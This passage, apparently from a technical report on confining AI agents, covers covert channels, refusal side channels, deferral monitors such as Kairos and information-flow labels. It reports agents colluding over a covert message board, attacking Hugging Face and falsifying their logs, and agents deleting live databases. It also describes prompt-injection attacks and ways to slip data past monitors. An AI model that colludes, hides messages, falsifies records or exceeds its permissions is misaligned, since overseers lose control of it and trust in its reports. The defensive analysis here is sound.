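where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th message. Suppose 93% of the firm's forms normally say "no change" and each of the other seven options accounts for 1%. Then $H$ is about 0.56 bits, and an agent that wants to remain statistically invisible needs about 455 forms to pass on the key. It could do so in 86 by using all eight options equally often, but anyone who counted the forms would notice. So a narrow form limits the leak and also makes detection easier.

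Researchers are also looking for tests that don't depend on how a text looks. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes measuring how useful a text is to different receivers. If a message helps one agent with a task much more than its apparent content would explain, it probably contains something hidden. The paper reports that this approach can detect schemes that survive paraphrasing and schemes that are perfectly secret in the statistical sense. This is consistent with the theorem about the warden, who has only the text and can't observe what it does for the recipient. The firm might use such a test on two of its own agents, but it would be much harder to apply to somebody who reads the supplier's mail.

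### What a refusal reveals

A monitor's decisions can carry information. For example, blocking some of the firm's orders revealed a confidential contract and so violated noninterference. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975), an informal working note, gives an early example of a security rule that opens a new channel. Under the rule, every new file gets the highest classification of anything its creator has read, so nobody without clearance can read it. But if other programs can detect that the files exist, a program can send a 10-bit message through the number of files it creates.

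*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a similar leak in AI agents. Suppose a planted instruction tells the office agent to open a file named after the hospital. The monitor refuses, and the agent receives the error "permission denied" instead of "file not found". The error reveals that the file exists, and the agent can include this in its next email to the supplier without having read the file. A monitor that tracks where data has gone finds no connection between the refusal and the email, because the refused call returned no data.

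One refusal reveals little, but a series of attempts on different files reveals which of them exist and which the firm protects. If the agent can get only two kinds of answer, each attempt reveals at most one bit. The agent can also pass the result through a harmless tool first, for instance by using a calculator to turn it into a number. Chinaei cites other work in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them.

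Chinaei's remedy, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of tool calls, including refused ones, and the data that passes between them. After a refusal, ARM draws an edge from the refused call to the next call, because the refusal may have influenced it. ARM blocks any later call that depends on a refusal through such an edge.

Chinaei tested ARM on three handwritten attacks. In the first, the agent tries to read a protected system file, is refused, and sends an email revealing that the file exists. In the second, untrusted data passes through an intermediate tool, and in the third, it sits in a single field of an otherwise trusted record. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler monitor that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed them all. Each decision took less than a millisecond.

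That shows the idea works in principle, but not much more. Only one of the attacks involves a refusal, no language model was involved, and Chinaei built the simpler monitor to isolate the benefit of the graph, not to represent the best competing systems. The paper also gives no false-block rate, which matters because ARM can block a harmless call just because it follows a refusal. An agent that waits a few steps before using what it has learned may escape the rule. The firm could remove part of this channel more simply by returning the same error for a missing file and a forbidden one, although the difference between success and refusal would remain.

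### What published defences leave out

Most designs for securing agents don't claim to stop leaks like these. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that enforce a policy outside the model, and identified indirect leaks and side channels as among the areas where such systems are weakest. They credited none of the seven with closing these channels. One doesn't address them, another relies partly on heuristics, and a third's protection depends on the policy someone writes for it. The developers of a fourth, CaMeL, demonstrated side channels in their own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an observer could learn a secret by counting how many times a program repeats a harmless request, and suggests capping the repetitions or combining them into one request.

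*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains why FIDES, another of the seven, does not rule out indirect leaks. FIDES attaches information-flow labels to data and prevents the agent from copying secret data into a public message. Somebody who can see the order of the agent's tool calls may still infer something about the secret data, and FIDES's security model does not cover timing or the length of network packets. To rule out indirect leaks, FIDES would essentially have to forbid every publicly visible tool call after the agent had read anything secret, much like Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file.

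Other designs differ in which leaks they cover. *PerMIT* (2026), a machine-checked defence for agents' long-term memory, does not cover leaks through timing or through whether a computation finishes. *Airlock* (2026), a sandbox built to contain even an attacker who controls everything inside the agent's virtual machine, is designed to minimise covert channels to the host computer but doesn't guarantee their removal. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, observes that most information-flow mechanisms allow at least one bit to leak per run, because a program can signal by failing to finish.

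These exclusions are reasonable if readers notice them. A proof that an agent "cannot leak" labelled data usually shows only that it can't copy the data openly. And the few bits a design permits in each run add up over thousands of runs.

### A message board between isolated agents

Covert channels are hard to use, and Millen could report only second-hand that malicious parties had ever tried. There is now a large, well-documented case of AI agents communicating through a channel that nobody intended for that purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents misused a shared service for software packages. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices.

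OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each meant to work alone. Some, mostly those with impossible tasks, were looking for a way to cheat when they noticed traces of other agents in the package service. One agent set up a message board there, and within hours more than 50 agents were using it. By the end of 13 July, five days later, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had gone on to attack the company Hugging Face. By pooling their work, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks none of them could have reached alone.

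In Lampson's terms this was a storage channel, since agents left data in a shared place where others could read it. They needed only the permissions for installing packages, and METR understands that the service wasn't designed to keep its users apart. A monitor that checked only whether each agent was entitled to use the service would therefore have refused nothing. On average, the agents posted a whole message or file every six or seven seconds, so the channel carried data far faster than the low rates considered acceptable in the Orange Book.

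Traffic on that scale should be easy to find in the logs, which is why the Orange Book recommended recording the use of channels that are impractical to close. But the agents also studied how to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had falsified parts of the record by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale.

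## Holding actions until more of their effects are known

Logs can help a company find out what its agents did, but only after the fact. A monitor could instead let an agent keep working while preventing its actions from affecting anyone else, and decide on each action only when it is about to become irreversible. By then the agent may have done something that reveals the action's purpose. *Kairos* takes this approach with a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine. It borrows the economic principle of postponing an irreversible decision under uncertainty for as long as waiting does no harm. Whether holding actions protects the office firm therefore depends on how much harm the delay does and what the monitor can observe in the meantime.

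### Staging, stalling and compensating

A monitor can stage a change to a file by applying it to a copy that only the agent sees. If the monitor later approves the change, it updates the real file. Otherwise, it discards the copy. An email can't be staged, but the monitor can stall it by holding it and giving the agent a stand-in reply such as "sent". Stalling fails when the agent needs the real answer to continue, such as when it requests a price from a website. The monitor then has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out.

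Other systems let an action happen and compensate for it afterwards. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS uses a separate agent to undo a recorded list of actions.

Some effects can't be undone. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a holiday. If the trip falls through, the software can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall a confirmation email. Their system makes the reservations immediately and holds the email until the whole booking is settled.

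To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues made workflows fail in five ways, such as through a timeout or a tool error, and counted how many of 500 emails that should have been held back went out anyway. With no protection, all 500 did. Compensation let 400 through, and restoring an earlier checkpoint let 200 through. Atomix and two older methods that also hold the email let none through. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email so that the software didn't treat it as irreversible, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. The method therefore depends on somebody knowing which actions are irreversible.

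### Deletions that nobody could fully undo

It can be hard to know which actions are irreversible, because that may depend on how the agent performs them. When the coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, the hosting provider, Railway, already had an undo feature. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately.

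PocketOS's founder at first thought the data was permanently lost, but Railway later restored it (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that another developer permanently lost data in July, when an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

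A 48-hour delay works well for mistakes like these, because a missing database causes obvious trouble while the provider still has the data, so nobody has to predict the harm. The delay would help much less with the office agent's clean-up function, since the firm may not notice that an old order is missing until a customer makes a warranty claim months later.

Few agents have even this much protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers and finds that the ability to undo effects on the outside world is even rarer.

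### How Kairos decides

Kairos gives the agent three channels out of its virtual machine: the project folder, the network, and the terminal through which the user assigns the task and receives the answer. The monitor can hold file changes and network requests, but it doesn't hold the answer to the user. For each outgoing file or network event, it goes through three questions in order:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the event? If so, the monitor refuses it.
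2. Do all the values that steer the event, such as the recipient of an email, come from trusted sources?
3. Is the recipient cleared for the most sensitive data in the event?

If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, the monitor releases the event. Otherwise it defers the decision. Let $G(e_i)$ be the values that steer event $e_i$, and $T_{i-1}$ the values that the agent has received from trusted sources so far. Let $\ell(e_i)$ be the sensitivity of the data in the event and $\mathrm{clr}(e_i)$ the recipient's clearance. The decision on $e_i$, given the trace $\sigma_{i-1}$ of earlier events, is then

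$$\delta(\sigma_{i-1},e_i)=\begin{cases}\text{refuse} & \text{if a rule forbids } e_i,\\ \text{release} & \text{if no rule does, } G(e_i)\subseteq T_{i-1} \text{ and } \ell(e_i)\le \mathrm{clr}(e_i),\\ \text{defer} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The monitor can't track a value through the language model, so it compares text. A value counts as trusted if it matches one in $T_{i-1}$, ignoring capitalization and spaces, and nothing the agent writes can add to that set. Only the steering values have to be trusted, because a summary of a web page will contain words from the page. The office agent can email public information to the supplier without delay if the user's task includes the supplier's address, but the monitor defers the email if the agent found the address on a web page.

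After a deferral, the agent continues speculatively, using the staged files and stand-in replies. The monitor must pass the held actions to a judge when the task ends, when something that builds on the held action is about to leave the machine, or when another action needs holding. The judge is a language model by default but can be a person. It receives the user's task, the policy, the trace, the origin of each value and the untrusted text involved. If the judge releases an action, the changes take effect. If it refuses, the monitor discards them and tells the agent that the action never happened.

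The judge can release only actions that the policy deferred, and it can't override a refusal. So an attacker who completely fools the judge still can't get it to release anything that an explicit rule forbids. If the judge's answer is unreadable, the monitor treats it as a refusal.

### The pre-commit hook

In the main example in *Kairos*, Alice's agent is setting up a repository and reads a guide that recommends installing a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits code. An attacker, Eve, wrote the guide. Legitimate guides recommend hooks too, so a monitor that refused them all would block a lot of ordinary work. But this hook comes from an untrusted page, so the policy can't establish that it is safe.

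The monitor therefore defers the decision and puts the hook in the staged copy of the repository. The agent continues its work and makes a commit, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve, and the policy blocks the request. Based on this evidence, the judge discards the hook, so it never reaches Alice's real repository.

A monitor that had to decide immediately could have allowed the hook and still blocked the theft of the key. But the hook would have stayed in the repository and run again at the next commit, perhaps on a computer without a monitor.

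### What Kairos guarantees and what it measures

*Kairos* separates confinement from authorization. Confinement means every effect leaving the machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside can ever observe a refused effect. These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, provided effects can leave only through the three channels, the monitor and its host computer are sound, and the company that provides the language model isn't working with the attacker. They don't cover covert channels or an agent that breaks out of the virtual machine.

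A monitor that released everything would also satisfy all three guarantees. Releasing the right actions depends on authorization, for which the paper offers measurements but no proof. Authorization also assumes that an agent following planted instructions doesn't disguise the values it handles. If the office agent encoded a password before emailing it to the supplier, the monitor would no longer recognise it as sensitive.

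### The measurements

The researchers tested Kairos on three prompt-injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attacks. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini respectively. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

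| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 / 82.7 | 37.8 / 53.3 | 52.4 / 66.7 |
| Marking untrusted text as data | 49.2 / 81.7 | 27.6 / 55.0 | 46.8 / 59.6 |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6 / 87.6 | 31.2 / 63.3 | 36.3 / 59.6 |
| A classifier that looks for injections | 9.5 / 40.1 | 0.9 / 0.0 | 15.4 / 47.4 |
| Progent, which limits tool calls to suit the task | 11.5 / 78.2 | 1.7 / 6.7 | 7.7 / 63.2 |
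| CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance | 0.2 / 38.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Kairos | 2.7 / 85.1 | 1.7 / 51.7 | 8.8 / 65.3 |

Kairos is the only defence in the table that stopped most attacks on all three benchmarks while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent. The researchers ran every defence themselves on AgentDojo, but took the other defences' results on AgentDyn and AutoDojo from the benchmarks' publications. They ran each configuration once, so small differences could be due to chance. On AgentDojo, Kairos also reduced attack success with two other models as the agent, from 28.3% to 1.3% with Qwen3.6-35B and from 32.3% to 2.4% with Llama-3.3-70B.

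The paper ranks defences by multiplying the share of tasks completed without an attack by the share of attacks that failed. On AgentDojo, Kairos scores 82.8 and Progent, the runner-up, 69.2. But an undefended agent (43.8) also scores higher than CaMeL (37.9), even though nearly half the attacks on the undefended agent succeeded and almost none of those on CaMeL did. A firm that could be ruined by one leaked customer list would have good reason to prefer CaMeL.

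The researchers also tested a strict version that refuses everything the policy would normally defer. On AgentDojo, attack success was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks instead of 85.1%. The policy on the origin of values therefore provides the security, while deferral and the judge let the agent complete more tasks. Because the strict version removed both deferral and the judge, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from waiting, and a judge that had to decide immediately might have done nearly as well.

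On AgentDojo without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the judge, and the judge wrongly refused only one of the rest. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the judge mistook the attacker's instructions in the document for the user's. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, so an attacker who knew the defense's design could probably do better.

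These results may not carry over to current agents, since all the models tested were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in October 2026. The tests also didn't use the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so an adapter turned each tool call into an event that included the tool's name and arguments. At the real boundary, the monitor would receive only files and requests, and would probably have to defer more often.

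The paper also notes that no existing benchmark includes attacks made up entirely of individually legitimate steps. Waiting should be most useful against these attacks, because the evidence appears only in later steps, but nobody has measured how well it works against them.

### Judging a whole task at once

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing such attacks. The system stages an agent's file changes, holds its messages in an outbox, and checks them all together before any take effect. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records that the message derives from the logs, so it can stop the message even if a search for the exact key would find nothing.

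Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks in which an undefended agent always caused a forbidden effect. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented 14 of these effects, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon prevented all 45. The tasks were built around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to catch, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. The rollback results are more informative. In 15 trials, Cordon discarded a failed step in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could always continue. Restoring files with Git, the usual tool for tracking code, typically left 73 differences behind, mostly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking.

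Cordon intercepts tool calls and requires information about what each tool reads and changes. It blocks tools that can't provide this information, or records that they have crossed its boundary. Kairos doesn't require tools to provide this information, but it has less information about what an action means.

### Code that misbehaves after release

The hook was detected because the agent made a commit before the task ended. An attacker who knew about the monitor could write a hook that does nothing until next month, or until it runs outside the virtual machine. The monitor would still hold the hook because of its origin, but the judge would have to decide by reading the code, which is error-prone.

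A policy based on the origin of values might not hold the clean-up function at all, because the office agent writes it at the firm's request, in a repository the firm named. That policy is designed to catch values an attacker has introduced, so it could miss a mistake made by the agent itself.

The firm could have its monitor hold every commit, and could add copies of the build server and the order database to the staging area. The new code would run overnight on the copies, and someone could compare the records in the morning before anything went live. This would catch a function that deletes too much on its first night, and is probably the best use the firm could make of staging. It wouldn't catch a function that goes wrong only on later orders, unless the test ran for nearly as long as the firm will use the code.

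### An email that depends on its reader

Holding the warehouse email gives the firm time to ask a manager whether the move is real. It also lets the monitor observe what the agent does next, which might expose a planted instruction. But waiting can't reveal how the clerk will respond, since the clerk responds only after receiving the email.

Holding the email can also cause harm. If the firm really is moving, the supplier may send crates to the old site while the email waits. The firm could instead send the email and follow it with a correction if it proves wrong, but that works only if the clerk reads the correction before the lorry leaves.

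### When held actions pile up

On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, Kairos had little effect on an agent that was not under attack. Under attack, an agent defended by Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. The paper attributes the loss to held actions that later steps depend on. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their utility, while those with two or more kept 62%.

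Approving one action doesn't make the next one easier to approve. If the judge lets the office agent email an address it found on a web page, the address remains untrusted, so the monitor also defers the next email to that address. Each new decision also involves a longer trace. The researchers suggest letting one approval cover later actions that use the same data and have the same destination, but this would require a precise definition of when two values share an origin, which text matching can't provide.

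The prototype can keep only one group of held actions open at a time. If it is holding a commit when the agent tries to email an unfamiliar address, the monitor must decide whether to allow the commit before it can hold the email, even if the next few steps would have shown what the commit does. In a long task, the monitor may therefore have to decide with little more evidence than it had when it first held the action.

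A refusal can also leave the agent with a false record of what happened. The monitor can discard a held email, but the agent's memory still contains the "sent" reply, and the agent may have planned several steps that assume the email went out. Kairos can only notify the agent, because it is designed for agents whose internals it can't access. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context along with its files, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

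Even approved actions can go wrong when a monitor releases several together. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that if two irreversible actions are waiting, the first may succeed and the second fail. The office firm might tell its supplier that a payment is on its way and then find that the bank has rejected it. Software that controls only the agent's side can't prevent this, because the email server and the bank would have to coordinate so that either both actions happen or neither does.

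## Limits that hold whatever happens downstream

The office firm can't see what its supplier's clerk will do with an email, but it can set some limits in advance that hold whatever the clerk, the bank or the build server does later. The monitor applies these limits just by comparing labels or adding up numbers, so nobody has to judge what an email means or what a piece of code is for.

### Trojan horses and the rule against writing down

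A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful and also something its user doesn't know about. Suppose an officer with access to secrets borrows a text editor from a colleague who lacks that access. The editor works well, but it also copies every file the officer opens into a public folder. It runs with the officer's permissions, which cover both reading secret files and writing to the public folder, so a monitor that checks the access matrix allows both steps. An agent that follows a planted instruction is in much the same position as the editor.

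In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula described a model that deals with this problem by giving every program and every file a level, such as "public" or "secret". Palumbo and colleagues, who apply the model to AI agents, summarise its two rules as "no read up" and "no write down". If $\lambda$ stands for the level, a program $s$ may read a file $o$ and write to a file $o'$ only if

$$\lambda(o)\le\lambda(s)\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda(s)\le\lambda(o').$$

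Anything the program carries from $o$ to $o'$ therefore stays at the same level or moves to a higher one. If another program reads $o'$ and writes elsewhere, the same inequalities apply, so the level never falls, however long the chain is. This holds whatever the programs are for. The borrowed editor can still copy the officer's files, but only to places that people without clearance can't read.

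Palumbo and colleagues tested the two rules on an agent with classified files and an email tool. It had to summarise an outside document that contained instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an attacker. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when its only protection was a warning in its prompt. It never sent them when the rules were enforced, and it still completed a harmless task every time.

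The rules don't cover covert channels, and they don't prevent damage. A public program may write to a secret file, so it could fill the file with nonsense. The rules also block harmless actions. If the firm gave its agent the level "internal" so that it could read contracts, the agent could never email the supplier, even about something unrelated to the contracts, because every email to the supplier would count as writing down.

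### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow labels are less rigid because they are attached to the data, so an agent that hasn't yet read anything confidential can still write to outsiders. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the Microsoft paper that introduced FIDES, uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source.

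When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people who may read both. If $R(x)$ is the set of permitted readers of $x$, then for any $z$ derived from $x$ and $y$,

$$R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y).$$

Suppose the firm and the supplier may both read the price list, but only the firm may read the customer list. Only the firm may read a summary of both. The monitor allows an email if every recipient is in $R(z)$, the set of permitted readers. Combining the summary with more data cannot add readers to that set, so rewriting inside the system cannot make the customer list available to the supplier. Integrity labels work similarly, in that anything derived partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted.

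CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, attaches similar labels to every value in a program. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a summary. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL's interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of each value and checks them against a policy at every tool call.

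FIDES also hides untrusted results from its planner, which is a model, by replacing them with variable names. Unlike CaMeL's planner, this one can choose to read a variable's contents, but FIDES treats everything the planner does afterwards as influenced by untrusted data.

Both designs trust the planning model, but TACIT, a system described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does not. The agent writes its actions as code in the programming language Scala. Confidential data arrives in a sealed container, and code may run on the contents only if it can't write a file, send a message or have any other outside effect. The compiler checks this before anything runs. The agent can therefore compare two confidential contracts and save a summary without the planning model reading either contract. The guarantee holds even if the planning model is hostile,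 but it depends on the compiler, the library that supplies the containers, and whoever decided which files were confidential.

In every system of this kind, someone has to decide which data to treat as untrusted. When Microsoft researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That gave a clear baseline, but a real firm has no list of the attacks it will face.

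### Where labels stop

A label protects data only as long as every system that handles the data keeps the label and obeys it, much as Lampson's transitivity rule required a confined program to call only programs that were trusted or confined. Garby found places inside CaMeL where this fails. One involves a branch of a program that doesn't run. Suppose two variables, A and B, both start as "true", and the program does the following:

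1. If the secret bank balance is high, it sets A to "false".
2. If A is still "true", it sets B to "false".
3. If B is still "true", it sends an email to an outsider.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in the second step. CaMeL labels a variable only when the program assigns to it, so B keeps its public label, the email goes out, and the outsider learns that the balance is high. Garby's own system, LLMbda, has a machine-checked proof that rules out leaks of this kind, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

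Labels can also disappear between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents, each running CaMeL. The first assigned tasks, the second read a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. A user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. The first agent then pasted its summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated requests from the first as trusted user instructions, so it emailed the data to the attacker.

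The proposed protocol sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a benchmark of 949 attacks, averaged over five models, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the new protocol. These tests used CaMeL without any policies about who may read what, so they measured only whether untrusted text could change the agents' plans.

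The firm could adopt this protocol for its office and bookkeeping agents, but an email to the supplier leaves the labelled system. The monitor can check that the clerk is allowed to read the text but can't stop the clerk from forwarding it to a competitor.

### Why labels spread

A language model reads everything in its context at once, and nobody can say reliably which parts influenced its output. The safe course is to give the output the labels of everything the model has read, which leads to what security researchers call label creep. If the office agent opens the hospital contract at nine, an email it writes to the supplier about pallets at ten is labeled for the firm only, and the monitor blocks it.

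In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents that pass data to each other. The simulation used no language model. The researchers generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because an agent that only passes a message along also picks up the message's label. They also spread less when there were more agents, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But more agents also meant more connections to monitor, and labels still spread when every agent had exactly the direct connections its task required.

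Another approach is to estimate which inputs mattered and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its method removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels for one small model, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. This trade is useful, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate that can be wrong.

The effect on ordinary work can be large. The Microsoft researchers measured the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that an agent running GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it:

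| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policies only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

No attack that violated the policies succeeded against either protected agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the lost work, except in the travel tasks, where the policies had blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

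Results for CaMeL are similar. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when an adapted version was run on the whole benchmark, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In Garby's tests on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. The loss is smaller with stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's policies were off in these tests, so the entire loss came from having to plan without seeing the data.

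### Declassification

The firm wants some of the blocked work done. The forecast email tells the supplier about the hospital contract, which only the firm may read, so a label alone will always block it. To send the email, somebody has to declassify the information by deliberately widening who may read it. The corresponding step for integrity is endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted.

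Neither step follows from the labels, because what the firm promised the hospital can't be worked out by intersecting sets of readers. Dongol points out that declassification needs a release policy for each task. Whoever writes that policy has to make the judgement that labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

Designers have tried to limit the judgement to a few decisions. FIDES can permit an email that its confidentiality rule would block if no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it. The Microsoft researchers presume that such a disclosure is intentional. That condition is a sensible defence against planted instructions, but not against the agent's own mistakes. If the user asks for a forecast and the agent accidentally attaches the customer list, the exception would let the email through because no untrusted data was involved.

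Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent on top of FIDES that knows the policies and can ask a person to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini, the agent needed about 19 approvals over the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES, and completed roughly as many tasks. They left out a similar option for declassification, preferring to have a person approve each disclosure, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

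They also assumed that the person would stop any harmful action. That is a strong assumption, since the testers in Anthropic's study let most dangerous commands through. People should catch more of them when they have fewer requests to review.

Endorsement can go wrong even when it follows from the user's own instructions. In Garby's tests, an agent that could endorse data completed more tasks than one that couldn't, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby regards this case as a limit of information-flow defences in general. The labels correctly record that the file is untrusted, but the user wants the agent to act on it anyway.

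Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes a stricter arrangement in which an agent's permissions never widen during a task. Before an agent reads protected data, the system removes some of its tools or destinations, which return only in a newly authorised task. Protected data may enter the new task only with its restrictions intact, unless somebody with authority declassifies it. Decisions to restore access or lift restrictions therefore happen at a clear point between tasks. Silverlock acknowledges that the arrangement does not prove every permitted output is safe, and that broad restrictions will also block harmless work.

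### Differential privacy

For statistics about many people, there is a way to release information without judging each release. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

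With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including somebody's record makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. Suppose the firm wants to tell the supplier how many of its customers ordered something this month. One customer changes the count by at most 1, so a standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon=10$, which typically moves the count by about ten. If the true count is 400, the supplier still gets a good estimate.

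The guarantee survives anything the recipient does with the number. Let $f$ be any later processing that doesn't use the original data. The event that $f(M(D))$ falls in a set $T$ is the same as the event that $M(D)$ falls in $f^{-1}(T)$, the set of outputs that $f$ sends into $T$. So

$$\Pr[f(M(D))\in T]=\Pr[M(D)\in f^{-1}(T)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in f^{-1}(T)]=e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(M(D'))\in T].$$

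If $f$ makes random choices, the same inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average. This property is called closure under post-processing. The supplier can combine the count with other files, feed it to an agent or publish it, and the bound stays the same. Unlike a label, the bound doesn't depend on anyone downstream cooperating.

The privacy losses from separate releases add up, though. Ten counts at $\varepsilon=0.1$ each give a total of $\varepsilon=1$, and a single record can then make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely. The firm has to cap the total and stop releasing counts when the agent reaches the cap. The agent must also get its figures only through the noisy procedure, because the guarantee fails if the agent can read the records and email them.

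Differential privacy suits the customer count much better than the forecast, because in the forecast the noise has to hide exactly the information the supplier wants. If the hospital orders as much as all the other customers together, the noise has to be large enough to hide a customer of that size. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the scale of the noise would be ten times the firm's normal orders, and the forecast would be useless.

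### What no useful release can rule out

Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful release can offer the stronger promise that it will never help anybody harm anyone. In her example, somebody knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a statistics office publishes the average, that person learns the woman's height. This happens whether or not the woman took part in the survey, so removing her record would not prevent it.

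The general argument builds such outside knowledge on purpose. Let $r$ be something that people learn from the release and couldn't have guessed before, written as a string of random-looking bits. A release that taught nobody anything of this kind would hardly be useful. Let $s$ be a secret of the same length, and suppose somebody already holds

$$z=s\oplus r,$$

where $\oplus$ combines the two strings bit by bit so that $z$ alone reveals nothing about $s$. Once the release reveals $r$, that person can compute $s=z\oplus r$. The full proof takes care of releases whose contents are only partly unpredictable.

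This is why differential privacy gives only a relative guarantee. It limits how much a person's record changes what others can learn, but not how much harm they can do with what they learn. The office agent's emails have the same problem. If a competitor knows that whoever won the hospital contract will double its orders, it can infer the winner from an exact forecast, even if the forecast doesn't name the hospital. To prevent this, the monitor would need information about what every eventual reader already knows.

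### Narrow output formats

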